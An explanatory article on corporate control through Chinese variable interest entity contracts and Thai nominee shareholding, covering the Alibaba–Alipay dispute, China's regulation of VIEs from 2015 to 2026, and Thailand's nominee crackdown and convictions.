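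They instead negotiated a settlement, reached in July 2011, under which Alibaba was to receive an interest in Alipay's profits or equity. Fried and Kamar cite an estimate that Yahoo's stake in Alipay lost more than 60% of its value.

In September 2019 Alibaba exchanged its profit share for 33% of Ant Group, the company that now runs Alipay. A few months later private trades valued Ant at more than $200 billion, making Alibaba's stake worth over $66 billion. But the VIE contracts had been meant to give Alibaba substantially all of Alipay's profits.

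### Control through a different company

By 2020 Alibaba had moved the shares in its main VIEs from Ma to groups of managers. Using information up to early 2021, Fried and Kamar argue that despite this transfer Ma could still control Alibaba's licences, as well as its board, through Ant, even though he held only 4.8% of Alibaba's shares and had no executive post there.

Two investment partnerships held 50.52% of Ant, and a firm called Hangzhou Yunbo managed both. Ma owned 34% of Yunbo and three colleagues owned 22% each. Any decision about Ant needed a two-thirds majority of Yunbo's owners, so the three colleagues, with 66% between them, could not pass one without Ma. If the owners disagreed, all the votes followed Ma's decision. He could therefore choose Ant's directors and get its executives dismissed.

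The next link is the Alibaba Partnership, which has the right to appoint a simple majority of Alibaba's directors. In July 2020 it consisted of Ma, 27 Alibaba executives and eight people from Ant. If the shareholders rejected one of its candidates, the Partnership could appoint someone else to serve until the next election. Shareholders could abolish the right only with 95% of the votes cast. SoftBank, the largest shareholder with 24.9%, had agreed to vote for the Partnership's candidates.

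A committee of six chose those candidates and helped set the partners' bonuses. Ma had a permanent seat, and two of the other members came from Ant, where he could have them dismissed, so he could count on three of the six votes. Fried and Kamar thought the remaining members had little to gain and much to lose by uniting against him.

Control of the licences depended on the same relationships. Ten managers controlled the main VIEs in 2020. Nine were members of the Partnership, including one Ant executive, and the tenth was an Alibaba executive. Their pay and careers depended on people whom Ma could influence. He could get them to threaten to break the contracts with the WFOEs, and Alibaba would be reluctant to sue because a court might void the whole arrangement. Under the contracts that Alibaba filed in 2014, disputes also went to a people's court in Hangzhou, Alibaba's base and Ma's home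 town.

Fried and Kamar claim only that Ma could have done this, not that he planned any of it. Parts of their argument are conjecture. Three votes out of six are not a majority, and a manager might refuse an order that would wreck the company employing him. Such a threat is also credible only if Ma stood to gain more from getting his way than he would lose on his own Alibaba shares.

Ma had even less power against the state, as Fried and Kamar acknowledge. Chinese regulators blocked Ant's planned share sale in November 2020, while he firmly controlled the company.

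The argument about the committee rests on Ma's power to dismiss Ant executives, which he reportedly lost when he gave up control of Ant in 2023. Of the five managers behind Taobao's VIE in 2020, only Jessie Junfang Zheng and Xiaofeng Shao are among the four named in Alibaba's 2026 annual report. Angel Ying Zhao, the Ant executive among the five, is no longer listed.

The mechanism Fried and Kamar describe does not depend on Ma. A manager who holds VIE shares because of his job will probably follow whoever can take the job away. That protects Alibaba's shareholders from a rebellious manager, but not from the people who run the company if they decide to use the licences for themselves.

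### When it pays to defect

A registered owner who takes control of the VIE for himself may gain a business, but he usually loses money on his other holdings, because founders tend to own shares in the listed company and those would fall in value. Suppose a listed group is worth $10 billion with its VIE and $6 billion without it, and the VIE alone is worth $1 billion to whoever runs it. A founder with 30% of the listed company would lose $1.2 billion on his shares by taking the VIE, which is more than he would gain, so he stays. If he has sold down to 5%, he would lose only $200 million on his shares and come out $800 million ahead.

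The temptation therefore grows as founders sell their shares, or when a founder leaves management but keeps his shares in the VIE. The Wire China's *Are VIE Structures Viable* (2021) calls this "key-man" risk, because the operating company's owners are typically the founder, chairman or chief executive, and their interests can diverge from those of the shareholders abroad.

Enforcing the contracts is slower than breaking them. The Chinachem case took 12 years, whereas the founder of T2CN stopped a business by taking documents. An owner who holds the company's seal and bank accounts could also stop its business.

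Morrison & Foerster recommended dividing a VIE's shares among several trustworthy people, ideally ones not heavily involved in running the business, and suggested placing trusted managers in the VIE. Alibaba has divided the shares, but among the group's senior managers, who know the business and could run it without the shareholders abroad.

Courts outside China offer little help against a defector who stays in China. The United States and China have no extradition treaty, and Fried and Kamar knew of no Chinese national whom China had handed over for breaking American securities law. They also report that Chinese courts generally do not enforce American judgments. A listing in Hong Kong adds little protection, because its regulators need mainland cooperation to investigate there. Insiders who travel or keep money abroad are more exposed.

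Arbitration is the exception because Chinese courts will enforce foreign arbitral awards under the New York Convention, and the Fuzhou court enforced Starr's Hong Kong awards under a similar arrangement. Fried and Kamar therefore think the choice of a Hangzhou court in Alibaba's contracts favoured Ma. Even with an arbitration clause, the listed company would most likely receive compensation and still be without its licence.

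### What investors pay for the risk

If investors take these dangers seriously, companies with VIEs should be worth less than similar Chinese companies without them. The accounting researchers Justin Hopkins, Mark Lang and Jianxin Zhao tested this by comparing Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets, among Chinese companies listed in the United States. About half of those companies used a VIE in 2017. *When Enron Met Alibaba*, a 2017 draft of the study, found that the ratio was as much as 35% lower for companies with VIEs. A revised version, which Emory University's *Jianxin (Donny) Zhao* lists under a new title in 2018, lowered the estimate to as much as 30%. At 30%, if a company without a VIE trades at twice the value of its assets, a comparable company with one would trade at 1.4 times.

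Two patterns in the discount support the idea that investors are pricing in these risks. The discount moved with events that changed the risk of government intervention or abuse by managers. It was also smaller in companies with a large auditor, institutional shareholders, politically connected directors or heavy press coverage, all of which should make it harder for insiders or officials to harm the company.

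The discount may have other causes. Companies use VIEs in industries that China restricts, and those industries face censorship and licensing whoever owns them, so some of the discount may come from the industry rather than the contracts. The researchers also found that companies with VIEs give to disaster relief and hire more staff than they need in order to please the government, which would reduce their profits. "As much as 30%" is the top of a range, so the typical discount is probably smaller.

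*Tolls on Entrepreneurs from Capital Market Distortions* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) estimates, from companies' choices of where to list, that entrepreneurs who listed overseas were willing to give up 50% to 60% of their firm's value to escape capital controls and other distortions at home. The estimate covers overseas listings in general, not VIEs specifically, but it suggests why the risk of a lower price did not deter founders from using VIEs.

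CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Lessons from Luckin Coffee* (2020) suggests that professional investors may also knowingly accept weak legal rights in exchange for a share in the Chinese market. It doubts that individuals who bought a fashionable stock such as Luckin, a Chinese coffee chain, understood the structure at all. As long as informed investors set the price, those individuals also get the discount for weak rights. In a stock traded mostly by enthusiasts, the discount may be too small to compensate for the risk.

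## China: why the state left variable interest entities unregulated, and the restrictions of 2026

Much of the legal risk that investors price into VIEs would disappear if China either permitted the contracts or banned them. In 2015 the Ministry of Commerce proposed a law that would have settled the question, but the legislature passed a version without the relevant articles.

### The 2015 draft

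The ministry published its 170-article draft Foreign Investment Law in January 2015. China had mostly decided whether a company was foreign by who held its shares, and the draft would have added a test of who actually controlled it. *Interpreting Draft Foreign Investment Law from VIE Perspectives* (Lv and He, 2019) explains how the draft's articles fitted together.

Article 15 counted control of a Chinese company through contracts as foreign investment, and Article 11 treated a company registered in China as a foreign investor if foreigners controlled it. Article 18 defined control as holding more than half of a company's equity or votes, being able to appoint more than half of its board, or having a significant influence on the board or the shareholders' meeting. The definition also included using contracts to exert decisive influence over the company's business, finances, staff or technology,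 which is what a WFOE does with a full set of VIE contracts.

Under Article 45, if Chinese investors controlled the foreign company at the top of a group, it could apply to have its investment treated as Chinese. Suppose a Cayman company has 100 shares, and its Chinese founders own 20 that carry ten votes each, while the others carry one. The founders have 200 of the 280 votes, or 71%, so the group could apply to keep its VIE. If they sell all but five of their shares and the buyers get one vote per share, the founders have 50 of 145 votes, or 34%, and the group could easily fail the test, even though its contracts would be the same.

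The exception applied to industries where China restricts foreign investment, not to those where it bans it. For existing VIEs, the ministry suggested that companies might declare who controlled them, have that declaration certified, or apply for a licence, but it did not choose among these options. The Hong Kong stock exchange advised companies with VIEs to consult it before applying to list, and required them to tell investors how they would respond if the draft became law.

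### The Foreign Investment Law

In December 2018 the legislature's standing committee began work on a much shorter draft, with 39 articles. It dropped the passages on control through contracts and the concept of an "actual controller". A new clause extended the definition of foreign investment to any other method that laws, administrative regulations or the State Council, China's cabinet, might prescribe. The legislature passed the law with that clause in March 2019, and it took effect in January 2020. The State Council can therefore bring VIEs under the ownership limits without a new law.

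Lv and He, lawyers at Han Kun, speculate that the legislators put off the question of VIEs because it was controversial and less urgent than passing a law to reassure foreign investors during China's trade dispute with the United States. This would explain why they put it off then, but not why it has stayed open for years since.

The authorities could ban VIEs explicitly when they chose to. In November 2018, a month before the shorter draft appeared, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council banned private investors from using VIEs or control contracts to take over non-profit kindergartens or kindergartens built with state or collective assets. China Justice Observer's *the VIE Structure Remains in Grey Area* (2020) predicted that officials would regulate VIEs in a few sensitive industries, such as private education, and tacitly accept them elsewhere.

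### The 2021 negative list

While the law did not mention VIEs, stock exchanges and securities regulators had to decide how to treat companies that used them. In 2019 Shanghai opened the STAR Market, a new market for technology companies, which accepted companies registered abroad, including those that controlled their Chinese business through contracts. The first VIE group to list there was Ninebot, a maker of electric scooters that also held a telecommunications licence subject to the 50% cap on foreign ownership. It listed in October 2020, 18 months after applying, although the exchange's normal limit was six months.

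After the listing, Ninebot's two Chinese founders held 25.79% of its equity and 63.47% of its votes, so the company would probably have qualified for the exception in the 2015 draft. The regulators may have applied a similar test informally, but they never said so. Chen (2022) cautions in *China's recent regulation of variable interest entity structures* that the approval did not make VIEs lawful in general.

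Chinese control did not satisfy the authorities in the case of Didi, a ride-hailing company. Its founders held 9.9% of the equity but 57.3% of the votes when it listed in New York in mid-2021 without telling Chinese regulators beforehand. The regulators opened a cybersecurity investigation almost at once, out of concern that American disclosure rules might expose data on Chinese users. China then required any company with personal information on more than a million users to pass a cybersecurity review before listing abroad. Chen reports that only two Chinese companies, both medium-sized, went public in the United States between the announcement of that rule and the end of 2021.

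The negative list that took effect in January 2022 contained a new note on overseas listings. A Chinese company in a prohibited industry needed its regulator's consent to list abroad. Foreign investors could not take part in running it, and their shareholdings had to stay within the limits for foreigners who buy shares on China's own exchanges, which are 10% for a single foreign investor and its affiliates and 30% for all foreign investors together. Stinebower (2022), in *China's 2021 Negative List Increases Risks of VIE Investment*, saw the note as harmful to VIEs, because contracts that let foreigners direct a company would count as taking part in running it.

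Few of the large VIE groups could have met those limits. SoftBank alone held 24.9% of Alibaba in 2020. But officials indicated they would not examine the shareholdings of companies that had already listed. It was also unclear whether the note covered VIEs, since it referred to a domestic enterprise and the listed company in a VIE group is foreign. Stinebower argued that it did, because draft securities rules of the time treated a VIE listing as an indirect listing by the Chinese business. The securities regulator has since cleared VIE companies to list abroad, which suggests the note did not have the effect she expected.

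### The filing rules of 2023

The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) had published those draft rules in December 2021. They allowed a VIE company that complied with Chinese law to list abroad after filing with the regulator. That condition left open whether the company's VIE contracts complied with Chinese law, so China Justice Observer went too far in calling this the first time that China had clarified the legality of VIEs.

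The final rules took effect on 31 March 2023. Before then, a Chinese business with a foreign holding company did not need the CSRC's approval to list abroad. Under the new procedure, according to Mondaq's *The Implementation Of China's Trial Measures*, a company must file within three days of applying to a foreign exchange, including an opinion from Chinese lawyers. The CSRC then has 20 working days to complete the filing. The rules apply "substance over form", so a Cayman company whose main operations are in China must file as a Chinese company does. Companies that had already listed did not have to file for those listings.

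The CSRC thus judged listings by their substance, while the test for ownership still depended on the share register. The filing procedure also let the regulator delay VIE listings without banning them. According to Caixin, VIE companies have waited 475 days for clearance, compared with 252 or 190 days for companies with other structures.

### Why leave the question open?

Robin Hui Huang, Youlu Yi and Sunny Xiyuan Li argue that China has deliberately kept the status of VIEs unclear, a policy they call "strategic ambiguity" (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Huang, Yi & Li on the Legality of the VIE Structure*, 2026). A clear ban would cut Chinese companies off from foreign capital, and clear permission would weaken controls that protect national security. The ambiguity lets the state admit the investment it wants and still act against the rest.

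Either banning VIEs or declaring them lawful would have had serious consequences. Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's regulations on variable interest entity structure and recent developments* (2023) cites a count of 196 Chinese companies using VIEs in July 2021, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, and a ban would have put all of them in breach. If the State Council had declared the contracts lawful, foreigners could have openly used VIEs to get around the negative list's limits on foreign investment.

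Huang, Yi and Li also point to the interests of the regulatory agencies and to rent-seeking, in which officials use their discretion to obtain benefits. The explanation based on agency interests fits the record well. Before Sina listed in 2000, it had informal assurances from the ministry that regulated its industry. A decade later the publishing regulator, acting alone, banned control contracts in online games. An agency may tolerate VIEs to help its industry grow or forbid them to gain authority.

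Evidence of rent-seeking is harder to find. The surplus hiring and disaster donations of companies with VIEs suggest they are eager to please the government, but do not show that individual officials profit.

Chen agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate but puts more weight on the danger to investors. If the authorities declared a VIE invalid, its foreign investors might have no effective remedy in China or abroad. China's investment treaties typically protect only investments that comply with Chinese law, so an arbitration tribunal could refuse to hear a complaint about a structure designed to get round that law. Tian, in *La "Vie" Continue*, likewise sees significant risks for American investors because it is uncertain how the Chinese government will treat the contracts.

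China has also tolerated foreign money before and later expelled it. In the mid-1990s China closed its telecommunications industry to foreigners, but the state-owned operator China Unicom needed capital. Foreign investors formed joint ventures with Chinese partners, which counted as Chinese companies and went into business with a Unicom subsidiary. In 1998, after Unicom had raised the money it needed, the government declared the arrangement invalid.

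Huang, Yi and Li accept that the uncertainty will continue but think commentators exaggerate it when they say investors have no legal protection. The authorities have not issued a general ban on VIEs in 26 years, and they exempted listed companies from the new requirements of 2021 and 2023. Chinese courts also ruled for Ambow and Starr despite objections to the VIE structures involved.

These facts are good evidence that the state is unlikely to dismantle all VIEs at once. They are weaker evidence that a court would help a single company's shareholders against a registered owner who refused to cooperate, because the foreign side lost the GigaMedia dispute, the only one whose outcome depended on the control contracts themselves. Huang, Yi and Li can reasonably reassure an investor with shares in many VIE groups, but Chen is more relevant to someone with all their savings in one.

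### The restrictions of 2026

The restrictions of 2026 apply to red-chip companies, a wider group than companies with VIEs. A red-chip company is registered outside mainland China but has its business on the mainland. Some own that business through shares at every level, which is lawful in industries open to foreigners. Others use VIE contracts because foreigners may not own the shares.

On 17 March 2026 the CSRC confirmed that it had told some red-chip companies to unwind their structures before listing in Hong Kong. In a statement to Reuters, carried in CNA's *China restricts some overseas-incorporated firms from Hong Kong IPOs*, the regulator said that it examined the "necessity and compliance" of red-chip structures, particularly those set up after the 2023 rules took effect. It called the guidance a standard regulatory step and added that five red-chip companies had completed their filings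 since December.

*Hong Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny*, another Reuters report, published by Zawya, gives two different explanations for the change. Three unnamed people said that China's state planning agency was worried about weak oversight of how such companies spent the money they raised. Tian Meng, a lawyer at Dacheng Law Offices, said critics had always accused red chips of dodging mainland rules and helping capital leave the country. Neither concern depends on whether foreigners own too much of a company, so a red chip that complied fully with the negative list could still run into trouble.

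VIEs nevertheless seem to have fared worse than red chips held through shares. Caixin counted seven approvals of red-chip companies between mid-March and mid-April, and all seven held their businesses through shares. The only VIE company cleared in the first months of the year was Manycore Tech, a software company, in February. The CSRC denied imposing a blanket ban.

Two AI developers were among the companies that had to decide what to do. Caixin's *China’s Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms’ IPO Paths* (2026) reports that StepFun converted its main Shanghai company into a joint-stock company on 3 April, apparently so that the Chinese company itself could list in Hong Kong. StepFun has many state-linked shareholders, who need official approval to invest abroad, so a foreign holding company was already awkward for them.

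Moonshot AI would find it harder to change. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, owns about 79% of the Chinese company, while investors including Alibaba and Tencent have put more than $2.2 billion into the group offshore. To dismantle the VIE, Moonshot would have to renegotiate the investors' rights to sell or redeem their shares, as well as its employees' share options. Unwinding a VIE takes six to twelve months, according to Caixin. The group and its founder may also face tax on the transfers.

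Chen Hao, a former sales executive at Xiaohongshu, a social media platform also known as RedNote, sued over his dismissal and the loss of share options that the group's offshore company had granted him. According to *赴港IPO前 小紅書遭前員工舉報 質疑VIE披露矛盾*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper am730, Xiaohongshu told the court that the offshore company and the Chinese operating company had no relationship of control. Chen Hao says he won about 850,000 yuan in early 2026, most of it for the options.

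In June he complained to the Hong Kong stock exchange. A VIE group that lists there has to show that its offshore company controls the Chinese business, and he said this was hard to reconcile with what Xiaohongshu had argued in court. The Standard's *Xiaohongshu's Hong Kong IPO plans face scrutiny after complaint about corporate structure* reports that the company denied having filed for a listing or that the complaint had held one up. No regulator has announced a finding against the company.

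Robin Hui Huang told Reuters that the VIE structure has to be ambiguous "because it's used to achieve two conflicting purposes". Companies can usually describe the structure one way to Chinese regulators and another way to foreign investors. Xiaohongshu's dispute put both descriptions before the same stock exchange, and Huang thought the company would have to deal with the problem whenever it tried to list.

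Reuters reported a stricter rule in November 2026. Its unnamed sources said the CSRC had told lawyers that red-chip companies set up after the 2023 rules were introduced must move their domicile to China before they can list abroad. The report, carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing to bar young ‘red-chip’ firms from listing outside mainland China*, says the sources asked for anonymity because the guidance was confidential. The CSRC did not immediately respond. One source said most of the red-chip companies that had applied since March had failed to persuade the regulator that they needed the structure.

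The same report gives conflicting figures for how many red-chip companies had approval to list in Hong Kong in 2025. Data from law firms and Reuters put the number at 50. But the law firm Han Kun found that one-fifth of 131 approvals, or about 26, involved offshore holdings, and that most but not all of those were red chips. The report does not explain the difference, which may come from how each source defined a red chip or what it counted as an approval.

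Reuters counted six approvals for Hong Kong in 2026 up to November, a fall of 88% from 50 or of at most 77% from 26, though the 2026 count covers less than a full year. The count of six is hard to reconcile with Caixin's seven in a single month, unless some of Caixin's companies planned to list outside Hong Kong. None of these totals separates VIEs from red chips held through shares, so they cannot show how many VIE companies the regulator turned away.

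If the sources describe the November instruction accurately, a new company in a restricted industry could no longer use a VIE to list abroad. It would have to sell shares in a Chinese company, and any cap on foreign ownership would apply directly to those shares. For these companies, the listing rules would enforce the ownership limit that VIE contracts were designed to avoid.

### Whom the cap kept out

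For most of the period since 2000, the cap did not keep out foreign money. Yahoo paid $1 billion for 40% of Alibaba in 2005. When Alibaba went public in 2014, Yahoo sold shares for about $8 billion and kept a stake worth more than $27 billion. The cap failed if it was meant to keep the gains from China's internet industry in Chinese hands.

Foreign shareholders got much less control for their money. Yahoo and SoftBank together held more than 70% of Alibaba when Jack Ma took Alipay out of the group, and learned of it only afterwards. At Ninebot and Didi, the founders kept most of the votes with a minority of the equity. The state had power over the founders because it licensed their companies and could investigate Didi or stop Ant's share sale.

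Foreign companies that wanted to run a licensed business themselves had more trouble than foreign investors who bought shares. When Walmart sought a majority of a Chinese online retailer in 2012, the Ministry of Commerce approved the purchase on condition that Walmart not use a VIE to operate the retailer's telecommunications business. GigaMedia, a foreign company that tried to replace the Chinese head of its games business, lost the business. Both companies were trying to direct the business, but these are only two cases, and GigaMedia's industry had its own ban on control contracts.

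The cap on foreign ownership may not fully explain why founders kept control of these companies and the state kept its power over them. American technology founders also hold shares with extra votes, without an ownership limit to encourage them, and China could have regulated Didi and Ant just as firmly if foreigners had owned them openly. But because of the cap, the companies that held the licences had Chinese registered owners. Those owners could threaten to take the licences, which made it risky for foreign shareholders to overrule the founders.

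The formal test can still miss a transfer of control to a foreign buyer. If a founder sold his high-vote shares in the Cayman company to a foreign buyer who kept the extra votes, the buyer could gain control of the WFOE and, through its contracts, of the VIE, without any change to the VIE's own share register. Under the 2015 draft, the group could have lost its status as a Chinese investor because of the same sale.

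## Thailand: local shareholders who hold for foreigners, and how officials look for them

Thailand bans nominee shareholding by statute, whereas China has left the legality of its control contracts open for 26 years. Under Thailand's Foreign Business Act of 1999, a Thai citizen who holds shares so that a foreigner can get round the Act's limits commits a crime, and so does the foreigner. Nominee shareholders are still common. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reports that large companies seldom use them but small and medium-sized ones often do, and that Thai lawyers suggest the arrangement when they register a firm (*В Таиланде ужесточат борьбу с иностранцами, ведущими бизнес через подставных лиц*, 2026).

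### The 50% line

Thailand's Foreign Business Act restricts the kinds of business that foreigners may run there. According to a briefing on Mondaq (2026), a company registered in Thailand counts as foreign once non-Thais hold 50% or more of its shares. At 49.99% it is a Thai company and may enter any business open to a wholly Thai one. The test is based on shares, not votes or board seats.

The Nation, a Bangkok newspaper, describes the three lists of restricted businesses attached to the Act. List 1 covers businesses that foreigners may not run at all, such as trading in land or growing rice. List 2 covers national security, culture, handicrafts and natural resources. List 3 covers industries in which the government thinks Thais are not yet ready to compete, such as brokerage and retail businesses with less than 100 million baht of capital.

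A foreign company can apply for a licence to enter a restricted business. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Tightens Foreign Business Certificate Eligibility Criteria* (2026), state-promoted investors and nationals of some treaty countries can apply for a simpler certificate. Both routes take time, and the certificate covers only certain activities, but a company with a Thai majority on its register needs neither.

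According to MGR Online's *เจาะลึกพบต่างชาติใช้นิติบุคคลถือครองโฉนดที่ดิน 36,277 ราย*, the Act punishes nominees with up to three years in prison, a fine of 100,000 to 1,000,000 baht, or both. A court can also order the company to stop operating and the holders to give up their shares.

The Land Code generally bars foreigners from owning land, and it has a stricter test for whether a company is foreign. A company counts as foreign if non-Thais hold more than 49% of the shares or make up more than half of the shareholders. If one Thai owns 51 of a company's 100 shares and two foreigners own the other 49, the company is Thai under the Foreign Business Act but foreign under the Land Code.

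### How the arrangement works

Suppose a foreigner wants to open a restaurant on the island of Koh Samui through a company with 1,000 shares. He takes 490, and the law or accounting firm that handles the registration finds Thais to hold the other 510. ПРАЙМ reports that they may be the company's employees, or strangers who accept a fee to appear as shareholders. Unlike Ms Tamm in the ferry example, they might not sign a loan agreement. The company's papers record that they paid for the shares, although the foreigner supplied all the money.

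He then needs a majority of the votes. If the company issues the Thai holders a separate class of shares with one vote for every ten shares, their 510 shares carry 51 votes. His 490 ordinary shares carry 490 of the 541 votes, or 91%. The register still shows 49% of the shares as foreign-held.

The foreigner controls who owns the 510 shares by having each Thai holder sign a transfer form in advance, with the date and the buyer's name left blank. If a holder becomes difficult, the foreigner fills in the form and the shares pass to another Thai. The form serves the same purpose as Halden's purchase option and, like a nominee director's undated resignation letter, lets him act without going to court. If the police find the signed forms, they can use them as evidence against him.

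Finally, the foreigner becomes the only director who can sign for the company, which gives him control of its bank account and contracts. The Department of Business Development, which runs the company register, treats this as a warning sign. The Nation's *Thailand Launches Massive Tourist Resort Crackdown on Illegal Foreign Proxy Networks* (2026) lists two such signs. One is a foreigner who holds the largest permitted stake and is also the sole signatory. The other is a Thai who appears as a shareholder or director in implausibly many unrelated firms.

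Some of the Thai shareholders also keep the companies' books. In eight provinces, the Department of Business Development found 29 accounting offices and 140 bookkeepers holding shares in 2,040 companies with foreign investors, or about 12 companies per holder, according to The Nation's *Thailand's DBD steps up nominee crackdown with finance checks* (2026). The department said they might be wealthy investors, but it passed their names to other agencies. Poonpong Naiyanapakorn, then its director-general, also warned lawyers and accountants to stop arranging nominees. He said foreigners cannot complete the legal documents without help because they are in Thai.

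Many of these companies may not be ordinary businesses. MGR Online reports that 31,516 companies and partnerships with foreign stakes of up to 49% own land. About two-thirds, 20,537, own a single plot, and 21,106 own no more than one rai (1,600 square metres). Some hold foreigners' homes. A foreigner who only wants a house does little harm to Thai competitors, but relies on the same kind of false shareholders as one who wants to take over a trade reserved for Thais.

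### Temasek, Shin Corporation and Kularb Kaew

The best-known dispute over Thai nominees arose from the sale of shares in Shin Corporation, which controlled the country's largest mobile network. In January 2006 the family of Thaksin Shinawatra, then the prime minister, sold 49.6% of the company for about 73 billion baht to Temasek, the Singapore government's investment company. Temasek bought the shares through two companies registered in Thailand. One was Cedar Holdings, in which a Temasek subsidiary held just under 49% and Siam Commercial Bank about 10%. A little-known Thai company called Kularb Kaew held the remaining 41% or so.

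Cedar counted as a Thai company only if its shareholder Kularb Kaew did. Foreigners held 49% of Cedar if Kularb Kaew's stake was treated as Thai, and about 90% if it was treated as foreign. Kularb Kaew's register showed a Thai majority, so the Commerce Ministry had to find out whether those Thai shareholders had invested for themselves or for foreigners. The ministry investigated during 2006 and passed the case to the police.

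The police investigation did not lead to a conviction, and Temasek remained Shin's largest shareholder for about a decade. In 2007 the government that the army had installed after overthrowing Thaksin proposed to count votes as well as shares. Foreign chambers of commerce objected, and the proposal never became law. Because the Act still does not count votes, foreigners can control a company through shares with more voting rights even when Thais hold most of the shares.

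### China Railway No. 10

On 28 March 2025 an earthquake in Myanmar brought down an unfinished 33-storey tower in Bangkok that was to house the State Audit Office. More than 90 people died. One of the two builders was China Railway No. 10 (Thailand), an affiliate of a Chinese state-owned construction group. Two days after the collapse, the Commerce Ministry began to examine the company's shareholders.

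The Thaiger's *ด่วน! คุก 3 ปี ชวนหลิง จาง* (2026) describes a company that was 51% Thai on paper. Zhang Chuanling, its Chinese director, held 49%. One Thai held 40.8%, a second 10.2%, and a third three shares. The registered capital was 100 million baht, so the two larger Thai stakes had a face value of about 51 million. The Department of Special Investigation, which handles major crimes, found that the Thai shareholders' jobs and incomes did not fit holdings of that size. It also traced more than 2 billion baht in loans from Chinese sources.

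On 18 November 2026, the Criminal Court in Bangkok found that the Thai shareholders were nominees and fined the company and Zhang one million baht each, according to an Associated Press report in The Straits Times, *A Chinese executive is convicted*. The court also sentenced Zhang to three years in prison and ordered the company to cease operations. The Thaiger's *Chinese director, Thai nominees jailed in SAO building collapse case* explains that the court treated the company as a foreign business because the three men held their shares for its overseas parent, and that the company had been doing construction work without the permission a foreign business needs.

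The two larger Thai shareholders received six years each and the third received three. The court cut those terms by a fifth because the men had changed their pleas to guilty, which left four years, nine months and 18 days for the first two. The Act's maximum for acting as a nominee is three years, and the first two men may have received longer terms because they were also directors. Zhang and the company denied the charges. The defendants can appeal this first-instance judgment, and a separate trial over the collapse continues.

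The company registered in August 2018, so it had passed the share count for more than six years when the tower fell. The evidence investigators later relied on was easy to notice, since the shareholders' occupations were already odd in 2018, but nobody had a reason to look. The fine is trivial beside the tower contract, which was worth 2,136 million baht, so any deterrent effect will come from the prison terms and the closure.

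Proving the case took time. The investigators sent prosecutors 46 files with 17,620 pages, and the verdict came almost 20 months after the collapse.

### Asking who paid

Officials could not do that for every suspicious company. The Department of Business Development has acknowledged that it used to put investors' convenience ahead of control over registrations, according to MGR Online's *ต่างชาติยึดเกาะ"พะงัน-สมุย" สแกนเจอ11,426รายทำธุรกิจ* (2026). On Koh Samui, 8,213 of 12,050 companies had foreign shareholders. Under Anutin Charnvirakul, the prime minister who made tackling nominees a national priority, the department began checking applicants before registering their companies.

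The first orders took effect on 1 January 2026 and applied to new companies in which foreigners held less than half the shares or served as authorised directors. They required Thai shareholders in these companies to hand over bank statements for the three months before they paid for their shares.

From 1 April, the director or managing partner also had to certify that every shareholder had paid with their own money and that none was a nominee. Thailand News' *Government Tightening Controls on Thai Nominees to Curb Foreign Proxy Businesses* (2026) reports that the department sends the names of high-risk signatories to the police's Central Investigation Bureau. A false certificate is itself an offence, and prosecutors can prove it more easily than a secret agreement.

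The order of 1 August required bank statements from both the Thai investor and whoever received the investor's money for the company. Officials check whether the amounts, proportions and dates match, and The Nation (2026) reports that the registrar rejects the application if they do not. RYT9's *รัฐบาลเพิ่มมาตรการตรวจสอบการจัดตั้งบริษัท* (2026) explains that the order also covered changes of shareholders, directors and signatories after registration. It applies even to companies with no foreign shareholders if a foreigner can sign for them.

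This method lies between the formal test and the actual-control test. An inspector at Lakeside Ferries who read only the share register would see Ms Tamm's 510 shares. If she had to produce her bank statements, he would also see that Halden sent her $510,000 just before she paid for the shares. He would not need to find the proxy or decide how much influence amounts to control, and Ms Tamm would have to explain the money.

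The bank-statement check works best when the stake is large and the nominee is poor, as at China Railway No. 10. The bookkeepers' holdings were worth about 2.53 billion baht in all, but only roughly 1.2 million baht per company, which a successful accountant could have in an ordinary account. She could pay with her own money and have the foreigner reimburse her after the period the statements cover, or he could give her the money more than three months in advance.

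The check can also flag genuine shareholders. A Thai cook who borrows from her foreign business partner to buy a genuine half share of their restaurant has the same bank records as a nominee. According to a legal article on Mondaq, officials may treat borrowed funds, or a foreign signatory without a clear reason, as signs of a nominee arrangement.

### From suspicion to conviction

Officials have given two very different figures for the number of companies with minority foreign shareholders. The Nation reports 118,016 companies with foreign stakes between 0.01% and 49.99%, and the government's deputy spokeswoman gave a figure of more than 118,000 in March 2026. But in the same month, The Nation's *DBD to tighten rules on foreign shareholding in Thai firms* (2026) attributed a figure of about 780,000 to Poonpong.

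The larger number is almost certainly the total for all limited companies. MGR Online's *บริษัทตั้งใหม่ เดือน มี.ค.69 มีจำนวน 7,588 ราย เพิ่ม 2.10%* (2026) gives 787,205 active limited companies at the end of March, and MGR Online's *ตั้งบริษัทใหม่ปี 68 จำนวน 85,251 ราย* (2026) gives 769,590 at the end of December. A count made in mid-March would fall between them. If 780,000 companies had foreign shareholders, they would make up four in five of Thailand's roughly 980,000 active companies and partnerships. The right figure is about 118,000, or 12% of that total.

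Most of those companies are close to the limit. MGR Online's *ครึ่งปีเจอบริษัทเสี่ยงนอมินี 3,270 ราย* (2026) counts 90,493 with foreign stakes of 40% to 49.99% in the 16 provinces that the department watches most closely. This is consistent with many foreigners wanting full ownership and taking as much as the law allows. It does not show that their Thai partners are nominees, because a foreigner with a genuine partner may also want the largest stake allowed.

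The department's other figures describe different stages, and newspapers often run them together.

| Stage | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | 118,016 | Companies with foreign stakes below 50% |
| Flagged | 42,169 | Companies rated high or very high risk in 16 provinces |
| Referred | 62,467 | Entities passed to 12 other agencies in the year to October 2026 |
| Referred for special investigation | 2,236 | The part of those referrals sent to the Department of Special Investigation |

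The number of flagged companies combines ratings that The Nation reported separately for ten tourist and border provinces and for greater Bangkok. The referral figures come from Sorranart Rattanarojmongkol (2026), in *Weekly Insight #47*, a newsletter on Thai politics. Referrals outnumber flagged companies partly because a referral requires little evidence. Poonpong said that the department would refer all 3,270 companies with minority foreign stakes that registered in the first half of 2026, while conceding that not all were nominee companies.

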